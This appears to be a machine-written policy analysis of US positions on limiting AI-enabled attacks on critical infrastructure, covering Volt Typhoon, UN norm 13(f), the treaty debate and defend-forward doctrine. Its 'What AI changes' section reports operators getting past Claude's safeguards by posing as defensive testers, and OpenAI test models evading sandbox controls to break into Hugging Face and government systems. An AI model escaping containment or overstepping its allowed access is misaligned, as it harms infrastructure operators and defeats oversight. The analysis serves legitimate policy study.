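# United States government positions on limiting AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure

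## Volt Typhoon and the attacks the United States wants to prevent

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would endanger the public or the economy, such as power, water, hospitals, finance and telecommunications. Its operators in the United States include large companies and small-town departments. They run it mostly on networked computers, so an attacker on another continent can reach it.

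An intruder in such a network may be there for espionage, disruption or pre-positioning. Espionage is copying information. Disruption is interfering with the service itself, for example by stopping a pump or wiping the computers that control it. Pre-positioning is gaining and keeping hidden access so as to be able to disrupt the network later. Espionage and pre-positioning begin with much the same technical steps, so a defender who finds a stranger using an administrator's password often cannot tell which is under way. Governments still treat them very differently. Large states spy on each other and expect to be spied on, but hidden access to another country's power grid looks more like preparation for war.

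States can try to restrain this conduct through a voluntary norm, which they endorse politically but which carries no legal penalty, or through a treaty, which legally binds the states that join it. The United States supports a voluntary United Nations norm against damaging critical infrastructure in peacetime and opposes a binding cyber treaty. A rule against damage does not clearly cover intruders who have not yet damaged anything, as in Volt Typhoon, the campaign at the centre of US warnings since 2023.

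### What Volt Typhoon did

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. Bamber and Shelley's *Major Cyber Incident* (2026) recounts how Microsoft and US and allied agencies jointly exposed the group on 24 May 2023. Microsoft's *Volt Typhoon targets US critical infrastructure with living-off-the-land techniques* traces the group's activity in Guam and elsewhere in the United States back to mid-2021. Microsoft judged with "moderate confidence" that the group was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

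The official judgement became firmer within nine months. On 7 February 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, published a joint advisory with the National Security Agency and the FBI, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024). The three agencies confirmed break-ins at multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater, and now had "high confidence" that the hackers were pre-positioning.

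The agencies also describe how an intrusion usually proceeds. The hackers first study the organisation, including its key IT staff and how its users behave. They get in through a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a router or firewall, and obtain an administrator's credentials. They then move from machine to machine until they reach the domain controller, the server that manages everyone's accounts. They copy its password database and probably crack the passwords elsewhere. Then they look for a way from the office network into the operational technology (OT), the equipment that runs pumps, valves and breakers.

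Throughout its intrusions, Volt Typhoon relies on tools already on the system, such as PowerShell on Windows, and avoids leaving malware behind. Security specialists call this living off the land. Antivirus software finds no foreign programs, and the commands resemble an administrator's ordinary work. The group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years.

CISA and its partner agencies judged that Volt Typhoon was doing more than spying, partly because its targets included water utilities, which have few secrets. Once the hackers had valid accounts, they did very little with them except return to check that the access still worked. They probably took the password database from three domain controllers at one victim over four years, and they took it twice in nine months at another. They also tried manufacturers' default passwords on operational technology (OT) equipment. In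 one confirmed case, they had reached a control system and were in a position to move to a second. CISA and its partners warned that such access could let the hackers tamper with the cooling of server rooms or with energy and water controls.

The move towards control systems is the strongest of these reasons. Long periods of inactivity and repeated password theft are also consistent with espionage, but a spy doesn't need access to a plant's controls to read its email. The agencies were still inferring intent from behaviour, and they described a capacity to cause an outage but reported none. Bamber and Shelley, writing for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, call Volt Typhoon a long-running espionage campaign that analysts have assessed as pre-positioning.

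### The warning to Congress and the router operation

A week before the advisory, on 31 January 2024, FBI Director Christopher Wray had described the threat to a House committee on competition with China. In *Statement of Christopher A. Wray, Director, Federal Bureau of Investigation*, Wray (2024) said the US intelligence community believed that China was "setting up back doors to cripple vital assets and systems" in case it invaded Taiwan. According to this assessment, China wanted to limit American help to the island. He gave the example of a major US transportation hub whose networks Chinese-backed hackers had entered.

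The FBI director went further in his spoken opening remarks, saying China's hackers were getting into position "to wreak havoc and cause real-world harm" (Washington Examiner, *FBI director warns Chinese hackers determined to ‘wreak havoc’*, 2024). The feared attack has a political target as well as a military one. Another official at the hearing described a simultaneous attack on hospitals, mobile networks and air traffic, meant to break public support for defending Taiwan (Radio Free Asia, *FBI director*, 2024).

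Volt Typhoon hid the Chinese origin of its traffic by passing it through hundreds of American home and small-office routers infected with malware called the KV Botnet. Most were old Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates. In December 2023, with a court's authorisation, US officials remotely deleted the malware and blocked the routers' links to the botnet, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. However, restarting a router would undo the protective steps and leave it open to reinfection.

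This was a law enforcement operation on American soil, conducted with a warrant and notices to the owners, and it did not rely on Washington's claims about acting inside foreign networks. It made it harder for the hackers to hide but did not remove them from the utilities they had already entered.

### Ten months in Littleton, Massachusetts

One of those utilities, the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, serves two towns about 30 miles north-west of Boston. Hackers had been in its systems since February 2023, and the utility found out only when the FBI called just before Thanksgiving that November, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months*. Nick Lawler of the utility told the American Public Power Association, a trade body, that he thought the call was a scam. The caller said that Littleton was one of about 200 victims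 and wanted him to click on a link sent to his personal email. Lawler believed it only after federal agents came to his office the following Monday and he saw the activity logs.

His doubts were reasonable, because Littleton generates no power and is not part of the bulk electric system, the high-voltage network that links whole regions. One possible explanation comes from the agencies' 2024 advisory, which says that some victims were small organisations with weak defences that supplied larger ones or served important places. Littleton's defences were weak, since a contractor had not finished patching a firewall and anyone with administrator credentials could reach the entire network. Federal officials then asked to keep watching the intruders, which left the utility exposed for about another month. After that, it rebuilt its network from scratch with CISA's help.

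The information the hackers sought at Littleton supports the official reading better than any general statement does. Dragos, an industrial security firm whose sensors the utility was installing at the time, found them moving "close to the utility's OT". They took no sensitive customer data. A Dragos expert told The Record that they were after OT operating procedures and data on the physical layout of the grid. An attacker needs that kind of information to know where to strike. Outsiders cannot check all of this, because Dragos sells the product featured in its case study and some details stayed secret during the police investigation. But the theft of this data complicates a claim in the 2024 advisory, where the agencies cited industry reports that the group removes no data except credentials.

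### China's denial

Beijing rejects this account. In October 2024, a spokeswoman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cited Chinese research bodies that had concluded Volt Typhoon was "an international ransomware group" (*Spokesperson's Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping*, 2024). The research bodies accused Washington of inventing the link to the Chinese state to cover up its own cyberattacks. The security company Trellix publicly objected to that line of research, and one of its researchers called a report in the series a likely attempt to manipulate public perceptions, according to The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research*.

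In a private meeting at a Geneva summit in December 2024, however, Chinese officials made remarks that the American delegation understood as admitting the intrusions and linking them to US support for Taiwan. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* summarises it. The headline is stronger than the evidence, since the remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025), a spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the story disinformation and complained of US cyberattacks on China's own critical infrastructure.

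The Geneva meeting concentrated on Volt Typhoon, though the two sides also mentioned Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese operation that had captured calls and text messages of senior American officials. US officials see Salt Typhoon as similar to the spying that the United States itself does, but they see Volt Typhoon as an unacceptable provocation. So they want to prevent a foreign power from holding civilian services at risk, but they are not asking China to stop collecting intelligence.

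### What remained in 2026

The router operation did not end the campaign. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, published its findings on a successor network on 28 October 2026. Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026) describes chains of hijacked routers, smart devices and business equipment that Volt Typhoon assembles for a chosen target and then cleans up. The researchers first saw consistent activity in November 2023, shortly before the first action against the KV Botnet, so the replacement was already running when the government acted.

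Over three years the lab notified hundreds of victims, including telecommunications providers, defence contractors, and water, energy, rail and emergency services. Hawaii, California and Texas drew the most attention, which fits a focus on American operations in the Indo-Pacific. The hackers used at least four flaws then unknown to the equipment's makers. The lead researcher, Michael Horka, told Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, that they could build a new chain in under two minutes and kept a session going for about four hours. He called the system hard to disrupt "because there isn’t one network to take down", and warned against treating his observations as a full count of the group's activity. Sources told DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, that Energy Department facilities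 and utilities were also affected.

In April 2026, CISA and partner agencies in Britain, Germany, Japan and elsewhere listed Volt Typhoon among the Chinese groups that work through hijacked devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). In June, CISA's acting chief called major infrastructure disruptions inevitable. *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* (Geller, 2026) describes a shift in US strategy from prevention towards resilience.

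In August, federal authorities carried out another takedown, disrupting a Chinese-backed network used in a years-long campaign against targets that included the Energy Department and power companies, according to Jones (2026), in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*. FBI Director Kash Patel announced the disruption of "a global botnet and hacking platform" in a statement carried by FOX 13's *US shuts down China-linked hacking tools accused of targeting NASA, federal agencies*. Neither account links the network to Volt Typhoon by name. These episodes suggest that the United States can keep disrupting the hackers' tools without preventing the hackers from replacing them.

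### What AI changes

There is no public evidence that Volt Typhoon uses AI. The agencies' 2024 overview of its methods does not mention AI, and neither do the 2026 findings on Silent Train. Rebuilding a chain in two minutes takes automation, but ordinary scripts can do that. The group may use AI in ways that outsiders have not seen.

Volt Typhoon has a clear reason to want to use AI. Studying a utility's staff, testing passwords and learning the layout of a control network are slow, skilled jobs. The group has to repeat them for every victim and then return for years, so the number of skilled people a state has limits how many networks it can keep access to at once. Wray told Congress that China-backed hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if all of that staff worked on China. An AI system that did most of the work would loosen China's limit further.

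A Chinese state-sponsored group has already tried this with Anthropic's AI model Claude, according to the company's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The group, which Anthropic labels GTG-1002, went after about 30 targets around the world, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own, according to Anthropic's figures as given in Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm running defensive tests.

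That makes GTG-1002 an AI-enabled cyberattack in the full sense, with the AI doing a substantial part of the work under human direction. Anthropic classed it as espionage, which Washington tolerates in practice. But the early steps of a spying operation are so similar to those of a Volt Typhoon intrusion that a model that can do one can probably do much of the other.

Hospitals and power companies are good targets for criminals seeking money because they cannot easily stop working. Criminals were already using ransomware to lock up energy firms' data and demand payment, with no reported help from AI. Anthropic says that cybercriminals continually look for ways around its safeguards. US policy has difficulty reaching these gangs because a norm between governments restrains a gang only if the government where it lives chooses to enforce the norm, and cheaper attacks mean more gangs to enforce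 it against.

When AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little human direction, break into a system, there may be no attacker in the usual sense. In July 2026, the AI company OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them in a sealed environment with certain safeguards switched off to see their full ability. The models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's technical report calls these actions unintended and attributes them to the models' attempts to solve the test. Researchers told Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, that better security controls alone will not prevent a repeat. That September, Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange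 Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

The Hugging Face incident didn't cut off anyone's electricity or water. But the US case against Volt Typhoon depends on inferring a government's purpose from an intruder's behaviour, and an AI agent that breaks in to finish a test could leave similar traces with no government behind it. If such an agent entered a Chinese grid operator's network from an American laboratory, officials in Beijing would have to guess at its purpose, much as CISA did with Volt Typhoon. The alert channel for AI incidents that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 would let Washington tell them that nobody had ordered the intrusion, but they would still have to decide whether to believe that.

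## The 2015 UN norms and the refusal of a binding cyber treaty

The closest thing to an international rule against operations like Volt Typhoon is a voluntary norm that government experts wrote at the United Nations in 2015. The United States helped write the norm and then promoted it. Under presidents of both parties, the country has also refused to negotiate a treaty that would go further.

### Who wrote the norms

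The General Assembly had asked for a Group of Governmental Experts to study the security of information and communications technologies (ICTs). Twenty states sent officials, including Russia, China, Israel, Pakistan, Estonia and Ghana. Michele Markoff of the State Department represented the United States. The group met four times between July 2014 and June 2015 and reached consensus at the last session. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015, A/70/174) lists eleven voluntary norms in paragraph 13.

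The Obama administration was already promoting the most important norm, against attacks on critical infrastructure, while the experts were at work. Secretary of State John Kerry said in Seoul in May 2015 that no country should intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure or impede its use. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping both welcomed the experts' report when Xi visited Washington that September, and the G20 leaders backed the norms in November. On 23 December, the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 70/237, calling on all members to be guided by the report. Pawlak and Painter, in *Resetting cyber relations with the United States*, call the country "a principal architect of the UN cyber framework". Painter is partly describing his own work, since he was the State Department's top cyber diplomat at the time.

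That framework combines the norms with existing international law, confidence-building measures and help for poorer states. A later expert group reaffirmed and explained the norms in a May 2021 consensus report (United Nations, 2021, document A/76/135), and a working group open to every UN member reaffirmed them in July 2025. Cuba still argues that the norms lack universal acceptance because only some states helped draft them. That objection is much weaker now that Cuba itself has joined the 2025 consensus.

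### Paragraph 13(f), phrase by phrase

Under paragraph 13(f), a state should not carry out or "knowingly support" cyber activity that breaches its obligations under international law and that "intentionally damages" critical infrastructure or "otherwise impairs" its service to the public, though nearly every phrase is open to dispute.

The word "knowingly" applies only to support. A government can't claim ignorance of an operation it runs itself, but if it shelters a ransomware gang, it can say it didn't know about the gang's attacks, and its accusers then have to show what it knew. If an AI agent run by a country's citizens breaks into a foreign network without anyone's instruction, that country's government has not knowingly supported the intrusion.

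The most important phrase in norm 13(f) is "contrary to its obligations under international law", which people who cite the norm tend to drop. Kerry's version left it out, as does the summary at the front of the experts' own report. With the phrase, the norm covers only what the law already prohibits. The experts confirmed this in paragraph 10, where they wrote that norms do not limit action "otherwise consistent with international law". In a war, for example, an army may lawfully attack some power stations that supply enemy forces, and a cyberattack on one of them could fall outside the norm. American officials usually call 13(f) a peacetime norm, but the word "peacetime" isn't in the text, so the exception for war has to come from this phrase.

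The phrase also leaves the norm open to the complaint that it adds nothing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, published soon afterwards, argued that Article 2(4) of the UN Charter already prohibits the threat or use of force. This complaint is slightly overstated, because most cyber operations fall well short of force and the experts also listed sovereignty and non-intervention among the principles that states must observe. But states disagree about when a quiet intrusion violates sovereignty. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that a remote operation involving computers on another state's territory does not in itself breach international law.

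The words "intentionally damages" in 13(f) exclude accidents. In 2017, malware that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence spread out of Ukraine and disabled companies and hospitals in countries that Russia probably had not meant to hit. Whether 13(f) covers those victims depends on whether "intentionally" also applies to "otherwise impairs". The phrase "otherwise impairs" also covers an attacker who locks a hospital's records without breaking any equipment.

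States have no agreed list of what counts as critical infrastructure. The experts only invited them to share their national views. The Department of Homeland Security includes film studios, so the Council on Foreign Relations critic reasoned that North Korea's hack of Sony was probably an attack on critical infrastructure. States later agreed to name the health, maritime, aviation, finance, energy and water sectors in a UN progress report, but the July 2025 report no longer named them, and El Salvador objected.

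### Protecting your own systems and answering for your territory

Under paragraph 13(g), states should protect their own critical infrastructure. Littleton's unpatched firewall shows that the United States also needs to do more to meet this norm.

Under paragraph 13(h), states should respond when another state whose critical infrastructure is under attack asks for help. They should also respond to "appropriate requests" to curb malicious activity coming from their own territory, with "due regard for sovereignty". In July 2026, Tonga's delegate gave an example of international assistance when thanking the partners who had helped after ransomware encrypted the national health information system.

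Requests to stop an attack are harder, because they may go to the government behind it. The United States could also receive such requests. A country attacked through hijacked American routers, like those Volt Typhoon used, could reasonably ask Washington to clean them up, and China could make a similar request about an out-of-control AI agent from an American laboratory. The United Nations experts warned that even if an attack comes from a state's territory, that may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and said that accusers should substantiate their claims.

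### A dormant AI agent in a water utility

Suppose an intelligence service places an AI agent in the network of a foreign water utility. The agent maps the pump controls, then goes dormant except for a monthly check that its access still works. It has instructions to stop the pumps if war breaks out. The water keeps running, and nobody at the utility notices the agent. Has the state that planted it violated 13(f)?

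Read literally, the norm does not cover this agent, because it applies to activity that "damages" or "impairs" infrastructure and the agent has done neither. Its conduct so far looks like espionage, which international law does not generally prohibit. In Egan's view, the entry is not automatically unlawful either, so a government could argue that both of the norm's conditions are missing: a breach of international law, and damage or impairment. Hidden access is also hard to call a "threat of force" under the UN Charter, because a threat normally has to be communicated to its target.

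The opposing argument, based on purpose, is that planting the agent and stopping the pumps are parts of one operation, and that the norm would be of little use to a water utility if it applied only after the water stopped. Other parts of paragraph 13 offer some support. Under 13(i), which mainly concerns supply chains, states should seek to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions", a phrase that fits a dormant agent well. Under 13(a), they should cooperate to prevent practices that may threaten international peace. Discovering an intrusion may also cause impairment, as it did in Littleton, which had to rebuild its network although nobody had interfered with the water or the power.

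AI strengthens this second argument. Ordinary malware of this kind waits for an operator, so its owner can say that no one has yet decided to cause damage. An AI agent can decide for itself when the condition for attacking has been met, so planting it may be the last decision any official makes. If the agent misreads the news and stops the pumps in peacetime, the state can hardly call the damage an accident, because it installed the agent to stop them.

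Even so, the literal reading fits the text better. The experts wrote about damage and impairment, and they could have added preparation if all twenty governments had wanted to. The norm therefore gives the United States its weakest support on Volt Typhoon, the case it complains about most. China could admit the access instead of denying it and still claim to have respected 13(f).

### The American case against a treaty

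On 30 March 2026, at the opening session of the UN's new permanent forum on cyber security, the US delegation rejected the idea of using a treaty to fill any gap in the norm. It said it would oppose any widening of the forum's mandate that "implies that there are gaps in existing international law" or creates new binding obligations, according to Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026).

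The argument long predates the Trump administration. In its 2011 cyberspace strategy, the Obama White House wrote that norms for cyberspace did not require "a reinvention of customary international law". The UN Charter and the law of armed conflict apply to what states do, whatever tools they use. Demanding a special treaty could suggest that cyberspace is lawless until enough countries ratify one. The European Union also considers existing law adequate. It told the forum in July 2026 that over 100 states had published positions, alone or through regional bodies, on how the law applies.

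The law can apply to a case without settling it. At the same session, Switzerland spoke for 33 states that share the American premise and conceded that important questions about applying the law remain open (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026). It listed sovereignty as a topic to discuss. The case of the dormant agent depends on sovereignty, so the claim that there are no gaps looks too strong. A more defensible claim is that governments should try to agree on what the old rules mean before they write new ones.

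American officials have also argued that nobody could verify a cyber treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but an offensive cyber capability consists of code, skilled people and knowledge of a flaw, and showing the flaw to an inspector makes it worthless. AI makes verification harder because the same model can test a company's defences or break through them.

This is a good argument against limiting capabilities. It's less convincing against a treaty that bans conduct, such as attacking hospitals, because victims can discover violations without inspections. They would still need to prove who was responsible, but the voluntary norm has the same problem and the United States supports it anyway. A treaty would, however, put a government that takes its legal obligations seriously at a greater disadvantage, because it would hold back while a rival cheated.

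The remaining objection is political, as American officials fear that a treaty written in the terms Russia and China prefer would give governments legal cover for censorship. The two countries speak of "information security", which covers content as well as computer systems. A code of conduct they proposed with four Central Asian states in 2015 included a pledge to curb information that incites "terrorism, separatism or extremism".

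Russia has given opponents of a binding treaty reason to worry. In the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), its delegation calls for binding agreements to strengthen "digital sovereignty" and accuses some non-governmental organisations and technology companies of spreading political propaganda. It also welcomes any state's right to exclude such groups from the talks. These positions are not objections to a short treaty on water systems and hospitals, but Russia and China would help negotiate that treaty too, and they would be unlikely to set aside the rest of their agenda.

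### The case for one

Russia told the working group in July 2025 that existing law could not apply to ICTs automatically and that claims that it was sufficient were "untenable". It wants a universal convention on international information security and, with several allies, submitted a concept for one to the UN in April 2023. A 2011 Russian draft listed both attacks on critical infrastructure and psychological campaigns to destabilise a society among the main threats. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by the Russian association NAMIB, shows the Russian delegation still pressing for binding agreements in July 2026.

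Russia cites the new UN convention on cybercrime as evidence of a gap in existing law, arguing that states would not have needed to negotiate it if the old law had been enough. The inference is weak because the convention is mostly about how police and courts deal with criminals, and a shortage of rules on sharing evidence has little bearing on whether one government may sabotage another's power grid. The convention does show that a deeply divided UN can still finish a treaty on a cyber subject.

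Cuba argues that voluntary norms depend on political will and that attacks keep increasing despite them. Ukraine's delegate countered in July 2026 that Russia has violated the UN Charter even though it is legally binding, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Israel added that negotiating a treaty without broad agreement on key concepts would be "premature and counterproductive".

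Ukraine's point is strong, though it would count against most international law if taken far enough. Norm 13(f) itself offers a better reply to Cuba. It covers conduct that is already unlawful, so victims already have whatever remedies the law provides, and a treaty that merely repeated the norm would add little for them. To be useful, the treaty would have to cover something new, and hidden access to civilian infrastructure is the obvious candidate.

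Supporters of a treaty have not put that at the centre of their case. Cuba and Nicaragua also resist applying the law of armed conflict to cyberspace, arguing that doing so would tacitly accept war there. This helps keep open some of the gaps they complain about. Not every government interested in a treaty shares their position. Egypt has described a binding instrument as "an indispensable pathway" but also joined the Swiss statement on existing law.

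China signed a joint statement in July 2025 regretting the lack of progress on binding obligations. A year later it asked for new norms, which need not be binding, on AI, data security, supply chains and critical infrastructure. Its version of the infrastructure norm would be stricter than 13(f). Under that version, which does not mention intent or existing law, states should not damage other countries' energy, water, transport or financial systems, and apparently should not steal key data from them. That wording would have covered the grid data the intruders sought in Littleton.

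### The binding cyber law Washington does accept

The United States has no general objection to treaties about computers. In 2006 it ratified the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe had opened for signature in 2001. Members must criminalise acts such as illegal access and data interference under their own law, and help each other obtain electronic evidence. These obligations concern law enforcement and don't restrict what members' intelligence services and armed forces do abroad, which helps explain why the United States could accept them.

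The United States has had a harder time with the UN cybercrime convention, which began as a Russian initiative. The Biden administration took part in the negotiations and let the General Assembly adopt the text without a vote in December 2024, despite worries that repressive governments would use its evidence-sharing rules against critics. When the convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, dozens of states signed, including Russia, but the United States did not. Russia has urged all other states to sign.

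### From the 2025 report to the permanent forum

The working group that reaffirmed the norms adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, after five years of talks. The Trump administration accepted most of it. In its statement, the US delegation welcomed the plan for a single permanent forum and the report's treatment of "existing international law", but dissociated itself from four paragraphs, objecting to references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. By the autumn the United States had dissociated itself from a fifth paragraph, according to its *Explanation of vote* in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. It joined the committee's consensus on the working group's resolution but insisted that the new forum must not bring "exorbitant costs" and that the UN has no operational role in training states. In the same document it rejected any UN control over AI.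 None of these objections concerns 13(f), although the 2026 US cyber strategy does not mention the UN framework.

The new forum, the Global Mechanism, works in five-year cycles and takes every decision by consensus (Global Partners Digital, 2026), so any member, including the United States, can block a treaty there. But the United States cannot keep the subject off the agenda, because the mandate it accepted in 2025 already includes studying whether the law has gaps and possibly drafting binding obligations "if appropriate". Its warning in March 2026 was an attempt to keep that clause from being expanded.

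When the forum debated the norms in July 2026, most speakers wanted to implement the existing eleven before adding any. That position suits the United States, but no American delegate spoke in the debate. Iran accused the United States and Israel of cyber operations against its critical infrastructure alongside their military attacks, and cited the alleged operations as proof that the norms have gaps. Israel dismissed the charges as ridiculous. South Africa and Malawi asked the forum's working-level groups to discuss norms 13(f), (g) and (h) when they meet in December 2026.

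## Defend forward and persistent engagement, the US doctrine for foreign networks

While US diplomats were promoting the UN norms, the US military was working out how to operate inside other countries' networks. Since 2018 it has publicly described this work as "defend forward" and "persistent engagement". Defend forward is the Pentagon's policy of disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, outside US networks. Persistent engagement is the doctrine of US Cyber Command, which runs most of these operations and contests adversaries continuously instead of waiting for an attack.

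### The 2018 texts and their 2023 successor

Cyber Command set out persistent engagement in a 12-page vision document that it made public on 23 March 2018 (National Security Archive, 2018). Rivals such as China and Russia were stealing secrets and interfering in politics through many small operations, none serious enough to start a war over. A force that waited for a major attack would let the losses from these operations accumulate. The command therefore wanted to operate "as close as possible to the origin of adversary activity" (quoted in Robert Chesney's *The Domestic Legal Framework*, Hoover Institution), so that rivals would have to defend their own systems and would have less time to attack American ones.

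That September, the Department of Defense (2018) adopted the idea in a cyber strategy and published a summary. The department promised to "defend forward to disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", including activity below the level of armed conflict, and to prepare cyber capabilities for use in a crisis. It also endorsed the UN norm against damaging civilian critical infrastructure "during peacetime". Disabling a hacker's server would be compatible with that norm, but planting code in a power company to prepare for a crisis would be harder to reconcile with it.

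The Biden administration kept the policy. The Department of Defense's *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* reports "a significant number" of operations under it since 2018, notably to protect US elections. The department promised to manage the risk of unintended escalation, which the 2018 summary had not mentioned, and to promote norms, which it expected to help constrain US adversaries. The 2023 summary does not discuss whether those norms constrain Cyber Command.

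### Who can order an operation

Under Barack Obama, a presidential directive required several agencies to vet operations that entered systems in countries where the United States was not fighting. Donald Trump loosened the process in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The memorandum allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations, according to the Pentagon's top lawyer, quoted in MeriTalk's *Congress receives long awaited memorandum from White House on cyber policy*. Congress waited more than 17 months to see the document. Chesney (2018) concluded in *The 2018 DOD Cyber Strategy* that controls had loosened but that outsiders could not tell how much.

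Congress changed the law in the same month. *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, a section of the U.S. Code, affirms that the military may act in cyberspace "short of hostilities", including for "preparation of the environment", the military's term for getting ready in advance. Secret operations count as traditional military activity, which exempts them from the stricter rules for covert action. They can be part of a war plan that the president or the defense secretary has approved "in anticipation of hostilities". American law therefore permits pre-positioning, which Washington condemns Volt Typhoon for doing. The statute neither names civilian infrastructure as a target nor rules it out.

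Another 2018 provision authorised proportionate action against Russia, China, North Korea and Iran if they waged a continuing campaign of cyberattacks on the United States. In December 2022 Congress added a version for any foreign power that attacks American critical infrastructure. The president must first determine that there is an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks". Volt Typhoon is a campaign, but lawyers could argue over whether hidden access that has damaged nothing is an attack. UN norm 13(f) raises a similar question.

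### From finding a server to holding access

Suppose foreign hackers are preparing to break into American ports through a rented server in a third country. To disrupt the server, Cyber Command first has to find it, for example by tracing the hackers' traffic. Then it has to get in, much as the hackers would, through an unpatched flaw or a stolen password. Chesney thought the military was more likely to disrupt an intermediate server like this than the adversary's own network. The operation may then take place in a friendly country that knows nothing about it.

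Once inside, the operators can copy the hackers' malware and publish it so defenders can block it. They can disrupt the operation by wiping the server or cutting its connection. Cyber Command reportedly did this to a Russian troll farm during the 2018 congressional elections. They can also stay inside to collect intelligence or keep the option of doing damage later.

The military may keep access to a foreign network so that it can cause damage later, either to prepare for a war or to deter an adversary. If it is preparing for a war, it wants the access to remain secret until the fighting starts. If it wants to deter an adversary, the adversary has to learn, or at least suspect, that something it values is at risk. Chesney pointed out that a defender who discovers the intrusion might not be able to tell which purpose it serves, and that the intruder may not have decided.

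"Hunt forward" missions are much less contentious than defend forward operations, despite the similar name. A partner government invites a Cyber Command team to search its networks for intruders, so sovereignty is not at issue. Since 2018 the command has done this in a number of countries, including Ukraine, and has exposed hostile malware it found there. The teams' findings can still help Cyber Command find targets for operations conducted without the host government's consent.

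### The March 2026 strategy

The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) contains the idea behind "defend forward" and "persistent engagement", though it uses neither phrase. The administration writes that "we must detect, confront, and defeat cyber adversaries before they breach our networks", which requires the government to act outside those networks. In 2018, the Pentagon already wanted to "preempt" serious attacks on critical infrastructure. The 2026 strategy differs mainly in tone and in the range of means. The administration says it won't confine its responses to cyberspace, and it boasts of operations in Iran and Venezuela.

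The administration's cyber strategy mentions norms once, in a plan to use "diplomacy, commerce, and operations" to make sure that norms and standards reflect American values. The word "operations" suggests that the United States will shape the rules partly through its own hacking. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Has a Cyber Strategy. Does It Have a Plan?* notes that the strategy contains no commitment to the UN framework or to international law, and warns that allies who built their own policies around the framework will notice.

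Omitting the norms from the strategy does not amount to withdrawing US support for them. The same administration had joined the UN consensus reaffirming them eight months earlier, and the strategy is only about five pages long and also leaves out any assessment of the threats from China and Russia. But it does mention cryptocurrencies, and a reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the norms matter less to this White House than they did to the Pentagon in 2018.

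### Private companies and AI agents

The administration also wants to "unleash the private sector" by giving companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) took this to mean that companies would attack hackers directly and independently, and asked who would vet the companies and approve the targets.

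Trump partly addressed this on 12 August with a memorandum, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It allows vetted American companies to break into and disrupt the systems of foreign criminal groups, under government supervision and with written approval for each operation. The law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) stresses that companies still may not hack back on their own.

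The programme is for use against criminals, but its definitions could allow operations that affect foreign states and infrastructure. Officials must assume that a foreign group is independent of its government unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. Yet the Pentagon warned in 2023 about "ostensibly independent" Chinese hackers whose targets match Beijing's military priorities. An American company could attack such a group as a criminal gang, and China could treat that as an attack on the state. Permitted operations can also extend to industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment. The programme's two directors cannot approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to a use of force, but operations within those limits could still do considerable damage.

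All operations must respect US international obligations. Norm 13(f) covers only conduct that already breaches international law, so an operation that respected those obligations would also satisfy the norm. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the memorandum still lacks details that will determine whether it works.

In 2023 the Pentagon planned to study AI-driven cyber capabilities and write principles for adopting them responsibly. In its 2026 strategy, the White House promised to "rapidly adopt and promote" agentic AI to "securely scale network defense and disruption". Disruption here means acting against someone else's systems, and "securely" is the only limit in the sentence. Just Security objects that the strategy lacks the technical, legal and policy safeguards that offensive agents need against loss of control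 and unintended escalation. Classified rules may contain such safeguards.

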